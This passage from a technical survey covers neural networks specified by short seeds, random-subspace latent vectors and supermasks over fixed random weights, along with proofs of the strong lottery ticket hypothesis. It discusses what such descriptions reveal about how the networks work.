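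The seeds could be shorter still. Each seed only has to distinguish a network from its parent's other offspring, and 10 bits are enough for up to 1,000 offspring. Only about 5.6 of those bits reflect performance, because a network only has to be among the best 20 of 1,000 to be selected. Over 500 generations, selection contributes about 2,800 bits. Achieving the same selection in one step would take about 2²⁸⁰⁰ tries, whereas the staged search tests about 500,000 networks. Other methods fit more into a short description by combining a seed with learned coefficients.

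With a billion frames of play per run, the evolved networks were roughly as good overall as those from three leading training methods of the time, though results varied greatly between games. To check whether evolution helped, Such and colleagues also generated random networks without mutating them and kept the best. Evolution beat this random search in all 13 games, but random search beat DQN, a well-known method based on gradient descent, in three of them.

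One of those games was Frostbite, in which the player jumps between moving rows of icebergs to build an igloo and must then enter it. In less than an hour, random search found a network that scored 3,620 points in one game, while DQN averaged 797 after seven to ten days of training. The network jumped down four rows of ice and back up three times, avoiding enemies, and entered the igloo as soon as it was complete. Its median score was still 3,170 over 200 games with varied starts, so it was not just replaying a lucky sequence of moves. The network was an exceptional find, since random search's overall score for Frostbite was 1,164. In the encoding that Such and colleagues used, a network with no mutations is specified by a single 28-bit seed.

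### Whether there is anything to explain

One objection to the example of an arbitrary seed is that its network has no task, so a short description can't be faulted for not explaining how the network performs one. This is only partly right, because a random network still computes a definite function, and someone might want to know, for instance, that it ignores one of its inputs. But without a task it is unclear which facts about the function matter, and a statistical account of random networks in general may be all that anyone wants (whether such an account amounts to understanding is a separate question).

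The Frostbite network's behavior does need explaining, because it enters the igloo at the right moment. It may respond to the finished igloo, to the player's position or to some other feature of the screen that usually coincides with them. The network would respond differently to an altered picture depending on which of these it uses. Its 28-bit seed, the generator's code and the full history of the search do not show which is right.

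The search history explains why the search ended with a network that plays well, since the search discarded those that played badly. But it cannot explain how this particular network plays, because any other winning seed would have the same history, even if its network relied on a different feature of the screen.

The argument from secure generators also extends to selected seeds. Suppose one network in a million plays well enough to be kept, and an interpretation method succeeds on 60% of the seeded networks that pass but only 50% of the truly random networks that pass. A test could then label a network "seeded" whenever it plays well and the method succeeds on it. The test would apply that label to 0.6 in a million seeded networks and 0.5 in a million random ones. A secure generator with a 128-bit seed should not allow even this difference of one in ten million. For a method given only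 the weights, a selected network with a short seed is therefore no easier to interpret than an equally good random network with no short description.

Selected seeds are therefore a stronger counterexample than arbitrary ones. They are direct evidence against the premise that the pattern that allows a network to be described briefly also makes it good at its task. The next seed after a selected one has an equally short description and uses the same generator, but its network will almost certainly play badly.

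## Networks specified by a seed and a short learned vector

Searching for a good seed is slow because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated networks, so finding a fairly good seed does not help to find a better one. If the generator also takes a short list of adjustable numbers, gradient descent can tune these numbers, because small changes to them make only small changes to the weights. Descriptions of this kind as short as two kilobytes can produce networks that classify handwritten digits almost as well as ordinary ones.

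### Training in a random subspace

In the simplest version, the generator calculates the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Rz,

where θ is the list of N weights, θ₀ is a list of random starting weights, R is a random matrix with N rows and d columns, and z is a latent vector of d numbers. Seeds fix θ₀ and R before training begins, and training changes only z. Each column of R is a direction in the space of all possible weights, and each number in z determines how far the weights move along one of these directions. However long training lasts, the weights stay within a d-dimensional slice of that space, called a random subspace.

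Suppose a network has two weights and does its task perfectly whenever they add up to 1. The starting weights are 0.2 and −0.2, and the seed produces the direction (0.5, 2). With a single latent number z, the weights are 0.2 + 0.5z and −0.2 + 2z, which add up to 2.5z. Setting z to 0.4 gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which solve the task. One latent number is enough because the task imposes only one condition on the weights.

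*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) illustrates intrinsic dimension with a list of 1,000 weights divided into ten groups of 100. The weights in the first group must add up to 1, those in the second to 2, and so on up to 10. From any solution, one can move in 990 independent directions without breaking a condition. The intrinsic dimension is the total number of dimensions minus the dimension of the solution set, here 1,000 − 990 = 10. A random subspace almost certainly contains a solution if it has ten dimensions and almost certainly contains none if it has fewer.

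Nobody can calculate this number directly for a realistic network, so Li and colleagues estimated it by training with longer and longer latent vectors. They recorded the length at which the network first reached 90% of the performance of an ordinarily trained one. Requiring equal performance gave erratic results because tiny differences in accuracy could change the estimate greatly.

| Task | Network | Weights | Latent numbers needed |
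|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Digits with shuffled pixels | Convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| Digits with shuffled labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| The Atari game Pong | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
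| Large photograph collection (ImageNet) | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | More than 500,000 |

For the fully connected digit classifier, the 750 latent numbers and two seeds take about 3 KB, compared with about 800 KB for all the weights. The required length of the latent vector varied by a factor of only 1.33 across 20 fully connected networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24. Li and colleagues concluded that extra weights mostly add directions in which the solution can change without performing worse.

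These lengths can provide evidence about how networks solve a task. A convolutional network applies the same small sets of weights all over a picture, so it can exploit the way neighbouring pixels tend to be related. When Li and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way, the convolutional network needed 1,400 latent numbers instead of 290, while the fully connected one still needed 750. This is good evidence that the convolutional network relies on local structure, but it comes from comparing the lengths of vectors in different experiments, not from examining the numbers in them.

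Li and colleagues treat the size of the latent vector as an upper bound on the minimum description length of a solution. The experiment with shuffled labels shows that this bound can be loose. It took 190,000 latent numbers to memorise random labels for 50,000 pictures with 90% accuracy on those pictures. At 32 bits each, these numbers take up 760 KB, whereas a plain list of the labels takes up about 21 KB.

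*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the intrinsic dimension of a set of solutions as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the set with probability one. Araya and colleagues point out that if all the solutions lie in a bounded region, the intrinsic dimension equals the full number of weights, because any lower-dimensional plane has some chance of missing the region. For practical use, they suggest accepting a small chance of failure or also counting near-solutions, as Li and colleagues did with their 90% threshold.

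A short latent vector can work when the region of good weights is wide in most directions and narrow in only a few. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) estimate how long the vector must be in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, using how sharply the loss curves in different directions and where the starting weights lie relative to a solution. Two tasks with the same curvature can need vectors of different lengths if their starting weights are displaced from a solution in different directions. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that a few thousand latent numbers are enough for every large network, and the ImageNet result is a good reason for caution.

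### Kilobyte models

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Kilobyte Models*, shortened the description further by storing each latent number in as few as 4 bits. The generator is one that Sen and Mukherjee introduced in *Mapping Networks* (2026), on the hypothesis that the trained weights of large networks lie on smooth surfaces with few dimensions. It calculates the weights as

θ = tanh(Rz + α‖z‖² + θ₀).

The term α‖z‖² adds the same negligible amount to every weight, because Dhayalkar chose a very small α. The tanh function keeps every weight between −1 and 1 and barely changes small weights. The generated network is therefore almost the same as an ordinary untrained network when all the latent numbers are zero.

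The procedure has four steps:

1. A program generates θ₀ and R from a 64-bit seed. For larger networks R would take up tens of gigabytes, so the program can produce it one block of rows at a time, using a separate seed for each block that it derives from the main one.
2. Gradient descent trains z and leaves θ₀ and R unchanged.
3. The program rounds the latent numbers to evenly spaced levels. It can then train them a little longer with the rounding in place, so that they settle at values where rounding does less harm.
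4. The sender stores the seed, the rounded numbers and a scale factor for converting them back. Some networks also have normalisation parameters, which the formula cannot produce, so the sender stores those in full.

With d latent numbers of b bits each and m normalisation parameters, the size in bytes is

db/8 + 4 + 8 + 4m.

Dhayalkar's smaller convolutional network has 105,866 weights and no normalisation parameters. Its description takes 2,060 bytes, made up of 2,048 bytes for 4,096 latent numbers at 4 bits each, 4 bytes for the scale factor and 8 bytes for the seed. The network classified 98.6% of MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 99.0% for the same network trained in the ordinary way.

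| What is stored | Size in bytes | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights at 32 bits | 423,464 | 98.99% | 91.06% |
| All weights at 4 bits | 52,965 | 98.72% | 89.28% |
| 4,096 latent numbers at 32 bits | 16,396 | 98.66% | 89.52% |
| 4,096 latent numbers at 4 bits | 2,060 | 98.60% | 89.11% |
| 1,024 latent numbers at 4 bits | 524 | 96.41% | 85.40% |

The comparison at 4 bits somewhat favours the latent vector, because Dhayalkar continued training it after rounding but did not do the same for the full set of weights. Without the extra training, the 4,096 numbers gave 97.49% on MNIST and 87.84% on Fashion-MNIST.

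The losses were larger on harder tasks. On Fashion-MNIST, a network with 538,081 weights scored 92.45% when trained normally and 88.16% when generated from 4,096 latent numbers at 4 bits. Another network, which predicted the type of forest from measurements of the land, fell from 96.1% to 86.6% accuracy even with 16,384 latent numbers. Accuracy generally improved with longer vectors, so Dhayalkar attributes the losses to the vectors' limited capacity.

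Counting a 2 KB script for the generator would roughly double the size of the digit classifier's description, but it would still be much shorter than a list of the labels for MNIST's 60,000 training pictures, which takes about 25 KB. Training has therefore put information about the digits into the latent vector, which can't be a disguised list of labels in the way that a seed selected to match coin tosses is a disguised list of the tosses.

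Dhayalkar also adapted ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 24 million weights, to recognise breeds of cats and dogs. Training a latent vector of about 4 KB gave 88.4% accuracy, compared with 91.4% from training every weight. As with RoBERTa, the receiver needs the original network as well, which is about 94 MB.

Two related methods use different generators. NOLA, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, adapts a pretrained model by adding weighted sums of random matrices, so the adaptation can be stored as a seed and the learned coefficients. *MCNC* (Thrash, Abbasi and colleagues, 2025) splits the weights into chunks and uses an untrained random network to generate each chunk from a few learned numbers. At a tenth of its original size, a small image classifier scored 72.9% on 100 classes of photographs, compared with 67.2% for the better of two pruning methods and 83.5% for the full network.

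### Using seeds to store weights that already exist

Dhayalkar acknowledges that the method does not yet extend to large language models. *SeedLM* (Shafipour, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) applied seeds to language models with up to 70 billion weights, but only to compress them after ordinary training.

For a 4-bit version, SeedLM cuts the weights into blocks of eight. It then tries all 65,535 nonzero 16-bit seeds for each block. Each seed generates three random lists of eight numbers, and the program works out how much of each list to add together to come closest to the block's weights. It rounds these three coefficients to 4 bits each, with a 4-bit exponent that they share, and keeps the seed that gives the smallest error. If K is the length of the seed in bits, P the number of coefficients and C the number of weights in a block, the cost per weight is

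(K + 4 + 4P) / C bits.

The 4-bit version uses (16 + 4 + 12) / 8 = 4 bits per weight. The 3-bit version uses four coefficients for every twelve weights, which gives (16 + 4 + 16) / 12 = 3 bits per weight.

Llama 3 70B, a language model, averaged 79.5% on five tests of knowledge and reasoning with its original 16-bit weights, 78.1% with 4-bit codes and 74.7% with 3-bit codes. Perplexity, a more sensitive measure, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would match the model's uncertainty about the next token. It rose from 2.9 with the original weights to 3.8 with the 4-bit codes and 5.7 with the 3-bit codes.

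At 4 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights still takes about 35 GB, including nearly nine billion seeds. Unlike a latent vector of fixed length, this description grows in proportion to the network. Its length does not depend on any pattern in the weights, so a block of pure noise would get a code of the same length. Shafipour and colleagues chose the block sizes by testing how well the method approximated random numbers from a normal distribution. The description is a quarter as long as the original because it only approximates the weights, as ordinary rounding to 4 bits does. Knowing the seeds therefore gives no new insight into what the network learned.

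### Reading the latent vector

A latent vector is more promising to study than these block codes because it contains everything that training contributed to the network. Dhayalkar reports accuracy and size but does not try to interpret the latent numbers, so what follows is an inference from how the generator works.

In one version of the generator, every entry of R is either 1/√N or −1/√N. For the network with 105,866 weights, increasing one latent number by 1 changes every weight by about 0.003 before tanh is applied. Roughly half the weights increase and half decrease, and the seed determines which. The change affects every layer and does not correspond to a particular unit, image feature or step in the computation. The network's abilities depend on the combined effect of thousands of such changes.

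Dhayalkar also tested a version with a separate latent vector for each layer. Each latent number then belongs to one layer, but only because the designer assigned it there beforehand. Changing the number still moves every weight in that layer in a random direction.

A different seed gives the latent numbers different meanings. In the example with two weights, suppose another seed produces the direction (−1, 1.5) from the same starting weights. The weights now add up to 0.5z, so making them add up to 1 requires z = 2 instead of 0.4, which gives weights of −1.8 and 2.8. The old value of 0.4 would give a sum of 0.2. Someone who saw only the numbers 0.4 and 2 could not tell that both solve the same task, or what that task is.

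The same happens with thousands of latent numbers. A new seed changes every direction, and training has to find a new value for every latent number. Yet Dhayalkar's smaller convolutional network did about equally well in three runs with different seeds. The standard deviation of the 2,060-byte version's accuracy was 0.07 percentage points on MNIST and 0.12 on Fashion-MNIST. Li and colleagues also found that the choice of random matrix made little difference. Results were less stable for one way of adapting ResNet-50 with only 2,048 latent numbers, where they varied by about 11 points.

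Even with a fixed seed, the individual numbers are only one of many ways to describe a position in the subspace. Replacing them with 4,096 different mixtures of the same numbers, and adjusting R to match, would leave the weights unchanged. *Sharp Approximation Rates* uses a similar change of coordinates in a proof to remove latent numbers that have no separate effect on the weights. If the entries of R come from a normal distribution and the change is a rotation, the adjusted matrix is just as likely as the original. A large value at position 17 therefore reflects the axes the seed produced as much as it reflects the network.

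The length of z is close to the distance the weights have moved from their starting point, apart from the effect of tanh, because the columns of R are almost perpendicular and have a length of about 1. Likewise, the distance between the latent vectors of two networks with the same seed is close to the distance between their weights. A researcher might find a combination of latent numbers that controls one behaviour, but only by generating the network and testing it.

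The argument from secure generators also applies here. If θ₀ and R came from real coin tosses, training would work the same way, but the resulting network would almost certainly have no exact description much shorter than its 423 KB of weights. If the generator is secure, no feasible interpretation method can do noticeably better on the seeded network than on the one made from coin tosses. This is true even if the method gets θ₀, R and z as well as the weights, because anyone testing the generator would have all of them.

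The argument does not settle whether networks trained in a small subspace are easier to interpret than ordinary ones. That would require an experiment comparing the two. Any advantage would have to come from the restriction on training, since a subspace generated by coin tosses instead of a seed would provide it equally well.

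## Training a mask over fixed random weights

A supermask only keeps or drops a network's weights, whereas a latent vector shifts all of them slightly. Researchers came across supermasks while studying pruning, which means removing weights that contribute little to a trained network.

### How supermasks were found

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin showed that a large network often contains a much smaller one that trains well on its own. To find it, they trained the whole network, removed the weights that ended up small, reset the rest to their random starting values, and trained again. They called the small network a winning lottery ticket. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, tested such networks after the reset but before any retraining. Applying the mask (the choice of which weights to keep) to an untrained network raised its accuracy on MNIST digits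 from chance level, about 10%, to nearly 40%.

Zhou and colleagues explain this by treating masking as a crude form of training. Weights that end up small have mostly been moving toward zero, so setting them to zero moves them the way training would have. The researchers then tried a stricter rule that favoured weights that ended up large and kept their original sign. Masks made this way reached about 80% accuracy on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. They also tried replacing the remaining weights in each layer with a single constant, keeping only the random signs. Accuracy rose to as much as 86% and 41%, so the sizes of the random weights had evidently not been helping.

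These masks still came from trained networks. Zhou and colleagues then trained masks directly. They gave each weight a probability of being kept, randomly chose which weights to keep at every step according to those probabilities, and adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent. The masks reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. Dropping weights weakens the signals passing through a layer, so they scaled up the remaining weights. With this correction and constant weight sizes, the best masks reached 98.0% and 76.5%, compared with 97.7% and 78.3% for the same architectures with trained weights.

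The digit classifier has about 266,000 weights, so its mask takes 33 KB at one bit per weight, compared with about 1 MB for the weights at 32 bits each.

### The edge-popup algorithm

Because of the coin tosses, training rarely uses the same subnetwork twice. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that this limited the method's performance, and designed edge-popup, an algorithm without coin tosses. It searches for what researchers now call a strong lottery ticket, a subnetwork that performs well with its original random weights.

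1. The program draws the weights at random and never changes them. It also gives every connection a score.
2. In each layer, it keeps the connections with the top k% of scores and treats the others as zero. It runs this subnetwork on a batch of training examples and calculates the loss.
3. For each unit, it calculates how the loss would change if the unit's total input rose slightly.
4. It uses this to adjust the scores of all connections, including those it has dropped.
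5. After many batches, it saves the mask and discards the scores.

The fourth step needs a trick. A connection is either in or out, so a tiny change in its score usually changes nothing, and the true gradient is zero. Edge-popup calculates the gradient as if the selection step passed each score through unchanged, which is known as a straight-through estimator. For a connection that carries the value Z with weight w into a unit whose total input is I, the new score is

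s − α × (∂L/∂I) × wZ,

where L is the loss and α is the learning rate. The score rises if the connection's contribution, wZ, would push the unit's input in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a layer has one unit with four incoming connections, and k is 50%. The learning rate is 0.05, and the loss is ½(I − 2)², so the ideal input I is 2.

| Connection | Z | w | wZ | Old score | New score |
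|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

At first the unit keeps A and B. Their contributions cancel, so the input is 0 and the loss is 2. The gradient ∂L/∂I is −2, so each score changes by 0.1 × wZ. C's score overtakes B's, so C replaces B, the input becomes 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and the loss falls to 0.125. D is still excluded, but its score has doubled, and it may be selected later.

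Ramanujan and colleagues proved that such a swap lowers the loss on the current batch, provided that the loss is smooth and the swap changes the unit's input only slightly. A larger change can raise the loss. For example, if the ideal input were 1 instead of 2, C would still replace B, but the input would overshoot and the loss would rise from 0.5 to 1.125.

### Density, width and initialisation

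The best-known edge-popup result is on ImageNet, where Ramanujan and colleagues masked several versions of ResNet, a family of convolutional image classifiers, and kept 30% of the weights.

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained | 25 million | 76.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained | 69 million | 78.1% |
| ResNet-50, masked, constant sizes | 7.6 million | 68.6% |
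| Wide ResNet-50, masked, constant sizes | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, masked, normally distributed weights | 20.6 million | 67.95% |

The masked Wide ResNet-50 matched the accuracy of the trained ResNet-34 with slightly fewer weights, but edge-popup selected those weights from 69 million. Training all 69 million instead gave nearly five percentage points higher accuracy.

Width helped because it gave the search more candidates. On CIFAR-10, a wide enough random network contained a subnetwork that, without any weight training, was as accurate as the full network with trained weights. Accuracy also rose with width when the mask kept a fixed number of weights. Masks that kept between 30% and 70% of the weights worked best. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible masks is largest at 50%, while a mask that keeps nearly all the weights leaves the network's output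 random.

The distribution of the random weights mattered a great deal. Masks did much worse on CIFAR-10 with two other standard ways of drawing the weights. On ImageNet, accuracy was over five points higher when every connection in a layer had the weight c, −c or zero than when the weights were normally distributed.

At 30% density, the mask for the Wide ResNet-50 takes about 7.6 MB. Without a seed, a sender would also have to list the signs of the 20.6 million connections the mask keeps, at one bit each, for a total of about 10.2 MB, so the seed shortens the description by only a quarter. Most of the saving over ResNet-34, whose weights take 87 MB at 32 bits, comes from not storing precise weight values.

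### Making the search more reliable

Edge-popup's user must choose a density for each layer. The proofs that good masks exist do not give the right densities, and there are too many combinations to try. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, count more than 18 million combinations for a three-layer network with only 950 weights. When they tried a range of densities on a small fully connected network for Fashion-MNIST, edge-popup's accuracy varied from 18.6% to 84.4%.

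The method gives each layer a second set of scores, as many as the first, that don't belong to any connections. The program ranks both sets together and keeps the top half. A layer with four connections has eight scores and keeps four of them. If three of those four belong to connections, the layer's density is 75%, and if only one does, it is 25%. Training can therefore reach any density. The extra scores are used only in the ranking, where they affect how high a connection's score must be for the connection to be kept. Freezing them at their random starting values lowered accuracy only from 80.3% to 79.9%.

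To get sparser networks, Christopherson and colleagues replaced the top half with a smaller share, the same for every layer. When they asked for 10% of the weights, double-scoring averaged 80.1% accuracy, with a standard deviation below 0.2 points. Edge-popup with 10% density in every layer averaged 73.5%.

Double-scoring tends to keep more weights than requested, typically 17 to 19% of the total in these experiments. In one experiment, a request for 5% produced a mask that kept 10% and reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for edge-popup at the same density. Cutting a double-scored mask down to exactly 10% after training reduced accuracy to about 70%. The method's advantage is that it finds a workable density without a search, but there is little sign that it finds better masks at a given density. Christopherson and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested it on large networks.

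Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, avoid the straight-through trick. They give each weight a noisy gate that can be partly open during training, penalise the expected number of open gates, and then round each gate to open or closed after training. On CIFAR-10, a masked Wide ResNet-50 reached 88% accuracy while keeping 9.5% of its weights. They report that edge-popup needed 50% of the weights for the same accuracy. The sparser mask can be stored in less than half as many bits. They also masked two vision transformers, one of which reached 80% with half its weights, compared with 87% for a fully trained version.

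### Masks that can also flip signs

*Signing the Supermask* (Koster, Grothe and Rettinger, 2022) uses a mask that multiplies each weight by 1, 0 or −1, which keeps the weight, drops it or reverses its sign. A small digit classifier kept 3.8% of its weights and reached 97.5% accuracy, about the same as with trained weights. A small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 kept 0.6% and reached 68.4%, compared with 68.8% for the trained version. Some deeper networks beat their trained versions, but the trained versions had overfitted badly. On a harder task with 100 classes, a masked 110-layer ResNet reached 46%, compared with 63% with trained weights.

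Koster and colleagues also used constant sizes, which makes the random signs redundant, because the mask can reverse any sign that the seed supplies. Training therefore sets every weight to c, −c or zero. The digit classifier has about 10,000 connections left. Recording their positions and signs takes about 9 KB, and the seed no longer saves any space.

### One random network for thousands of tasks

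*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) uses one network with fixed random weights for many tasks by training a separate supermask for each. Because the weights never change, learning a new task cannot reduce performance on earlier ones.

Wortsman and colleagues divided ImageNet into 100 tasks with ten classes each. Networks trained separately for each task averaged 92.6% accuracy and took up 10.2 GB in total. Masks over one random ResNet-50 averaged 89.6% with 195 MB in total, or 86.4% with 65.5 MB, about 0.7 MB per task.

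In another test, one network learned 2,500 tasks, each of which was to recognise MNIST digits with their pixels shuffled in a different way. The program could usually identify which mask an image needed. It blended all the masks in equal shares, then calculated which mask's share to increase to make the network's output more confident. Accuracy without task labels was still 94.9% after 250 tasks. Wortsman and colleagues found this method less reliable on harder and more varied tasks, where a network may be confident with the wrong mask.

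### Where the learning is

The random weights contain no information about the task, so everything the network has learned is in the mask. But the mask does not specify a computation by itself, because its effect depends on the values of the weights it is applied to.

The first section's network for measuring the distance between x and y can serve as an example. Suppose a random network has four middle units and each of its weights is 1 or −1.

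| Unit | Weight from x | Weight from y | Weight to output | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −1 | 000 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1 | 111 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 1 | 000 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 1 | 111 |

The mask removes A and C, leaving exactly the distance network. With another seed, B's weights might be 1, 1 and 1, and D's might be −1, −1 and 1. For positive inputs, B would then produce x + y and D would produce zero, so the same mask would give the sum instead of the distance. Ramanujan and colleagues note that their masks suit only the weights they were trained on.

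To understand a masked network, a person therefore has to apply the mask to the weights and study the resulting network. This is easy in the toy example. The twelve bits of the mask don't help until one sees which weights they keep, and then the explanation is the same as for the original distance network.

The length of a mask depends on the number of weights and the fraction kept, not on what the connections do. Reading the pattern depends on whether the remaining units have roles that a person can state, and the edge-popup scores do not show these roles. A high score means that a connection often pushed its unit's input in a helpful direction during training, but it does not show what the connection was useful for. The final mask has only one bit per connection, which records whether the connection was kept.

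### Evidence from inside masked networks

Few studies appear to examine features or circuits in masked random networks. Most research on supermasks measures accuracy and density, and reports little about the inside of the networks beyond the number of connections in each layer. Koster and colleagues found that the early layers of convolutional networks keep a larger share of their weights than most later layers. Tsayag and Lindenbaum found the same and relate it to the early layers' role in detecting simple visual features, but the counts do not identify any of those features.

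The most detailed evidence comes from Koster and colleagues, who trained a digit classifier 50 times with different random weights and compared the masks of its first layer, which connects 784 pixels to 300 units. With signed masks, 284 pixels had no connections in any of the 50 runs, compared with 144 pixels with ordinary masks. Sparsity alone does not explain this. The masks kept 2.8% of the connections on average, and if those had been chosen at random, a given pixel would lose all 300 of its connections in only about one run in 5,000. The ignored pixels are mostly in the background, so the trained masks encode where the digits are.

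This is a finding about the computation. It predicts that changing an ignored pixel will not affect the answer, but it does not explain how the network distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

Koster and colleagues also found that masks from different runs were very similar in the sparsest layers, and they suggest this could help identify important units. They acknowledge that some of the similarity is due to chance. Two random masks that each keep 1% of the connections match at about 98% of positions, because both remove nearly all the connections.

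Sparse masks may still make networks easier to study. In the digit classifier, each first-layer unit keeps an average of about 22 of its 784 connections. Someone could draw the pixels that excite or inhibit each unit and look for strokes or gaps, although a unit with few connections need not have a simple role. Any such advantage would come from having few connections, not from the seed.

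## Why a masked random network can imitate any other network

Researchers found good masks experimentally before anyone could prove that such masks had to exist. Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that every large enough random network contains a strong lottery ticket. Several groups have since proved versions of this conjecture, known as the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, and their proofs also show how many bits a mask needs to copy a given network.

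### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems involve a large random network and a smaller target network that it has to imitate once masked. The target can have any weights within certain limits on their size. With high probability over the random weights, there is a mask that brings the large network's output within ε of the target's for every input vector of length at most 1. The input length has to be limited because doubling the input doubles both networks' outputs, and so doubles any difference between them.

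Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the first proof. For a target with l layers, they used a random network with 2l layers and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The random network had to be enormous, with a width of roughly d⁵l²/ε² for a target of width d. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced the width to

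C × d × log(d²l / min(ε, δ)),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure and C is a constant. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, independently found another logarithmic bound. They compared it with the first proof for a target that has ten layers of 100 units, with ε and δ both 0.01. The first proof needs up to 2 × 10¹⁵ random units for each target weight, and theirs needs at most 630.

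The theorems also differ in how many targets a single random network covers. Malach and colleagues showed that a random network probably contains a copy of one target fixed in advance, while Pensia and colleagues showed that it probably contains copies of every target of a given shape at once.

### Adding up random numbers

The first proof needs so many units because it relies on drawing random values until a single one is close to the target weight. If the values are uniform between −1 and 1, only about one in 100 is within 0.01 of the target. The later proofs approximate the target with a sum of several random values.

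Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random candidates are 0.62, −0.41, 0.18, −0.27, 0.55 and −0.08. The closest single candidate is 0.55, which is off by 0.18. However,

0.18 + 0.55 − 0.27 − 0.08 = 0.38,

which is off by only 0.01. The mask 001111 selects these four numbers. The same candidates can also serve other targets. For a weight of 0.5, for instance, 0.62 + 0.55 − 0.41 − 0.27 = 0.49.

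Six candidates have 2⁶ = 64 subsets. The subset sums lie between −0.76 and 1.35, so they are about 0.03 apart on average. A seventh candidate would double the number of sums and widen their range only a little, so the average gap would shrink by almost half. So reaching an accuracy of ε should take roughly log₂(1/ε) candidates, as long as the sums don't cluster and leave large gaps.

George Lueker proved in 1998 that large gaps between subset sums are unlikely. With C log(2/min(ε, δ)) random numbers between −1 and 1, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every value between −0.5 and 0.5 is within ε of some subset's sum. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) proves a version for numbers on an evenly spaced grid, and the proof shows where the logarithm comes from. A value is covered if some subset sum is close enough to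 it. A new random number X covers the value z whenever z − X was already covered, because adding X to the old subset gives a sum close to z. Until about half the values are covered, each new number increases the count of covered values by at least about an eighth on average. After that, each new number shrinks the uncovered remainder by a constant fraction. Because both changes are exponential, covering the whole range takes only a logarithmic number of steps.

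Orseau and colleagues use a method closer to writing a number in binary. If the candidates were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64, the first six binary digits of 0.37 would give the mask 010111. The selected candidates would add up to 0.359, and the error of 0.011 is almost the same as with the six random candidates. Random numbers don't form such a series, so they draw the candidates from a distribution with many small values. This makes it likely that some candidate falls near each size in a series where each size is about two thirds of the one before. They then go through the candidates from largest to smallest and subtract each one that fits into what remains of the target weight.

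### From one weight to a whole network

A connection in the target network multiplies its input by a weight, and a block of middle units in the random network approximates this multiplication. A middle unit with an incoming weight of 0.6 and an outgoing weight of 0.3 multiplies positive inputs by 0.18 and outputs zero for negative ones. With weights of −0.6 and −0.3, it multiplies negative inputs by 0.18 and outputs zero for positive ones. The candidates are therefore the products of incoming and outgoing weights, and the block needs separate sets of them for positive and negative inputs. With six candidates in each set, twelve middle units replace one target connection. For an input of 0.5, the set in the example outputs 0.19, compared with 0.185 from the target connection.

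To copy a whole layer, Pensia and colleagues give each input its own block of middle units and remove the connections between that block and the other inputs. Each middle unit has a separate random weight to every unit in the next layer, so the mask can select a different subset of the block for each next-layer unit. Because all the units in the next layer can share the same block, this construction needs fewer units than the one by Orseau and colleagues. It uses two random layers for each target layer, so the random network has to be twice as deep as the target. Kumar and colleagues cite later proofs that need only l + 1 layers for a target with l layers, and others that cover convolutional networks.

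The copy of each layer is slightly wrong, and the next layer receives the wrong numbers as its input. Pensia and colleagues assume that the target's weight matrices never make a vector longer, so later layers pass on an earlier error without amplifying it. If each layer adds an error of at most ε/2l relative to the size of its input, the total is at most

(1 + ε/2l)ˡ − 1 < ε.

With ten layers and ε = 0.01, each layer may add 0.0005, and the total is just over 0.005.

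Without that assumption, errors can multiply from layer to layer. Orseau and colleagues calculated that in the worst case the error allowed in each weight shrinks exponentially with depth. The number of candidates needed depends on the logarithm of that error, so it grows only in proportion to the depth. In their ten-layer example, the bound rises from 630 units per target weight to 2,450.

### Attention and transformers

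These proofs did not cover attention, a central part of the transformer architecture used in modern language models. An attention head computes how much information each position in a text takes from each of the others. It multiplies the numbers at one position by a query matrix and the numbers at another by a key matrix, then takes the inner product of the two results as a score. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Two more matrices, called value and output, determine what information the first position takes from the others.

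A mask over a random query matrix cannot imitate an arbitrary query matrix, since there is only one candidate for each entry. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, avoid this problem by treating the query and key matrices as a pair. Apart from a scaling factor, the score for positions i and j is

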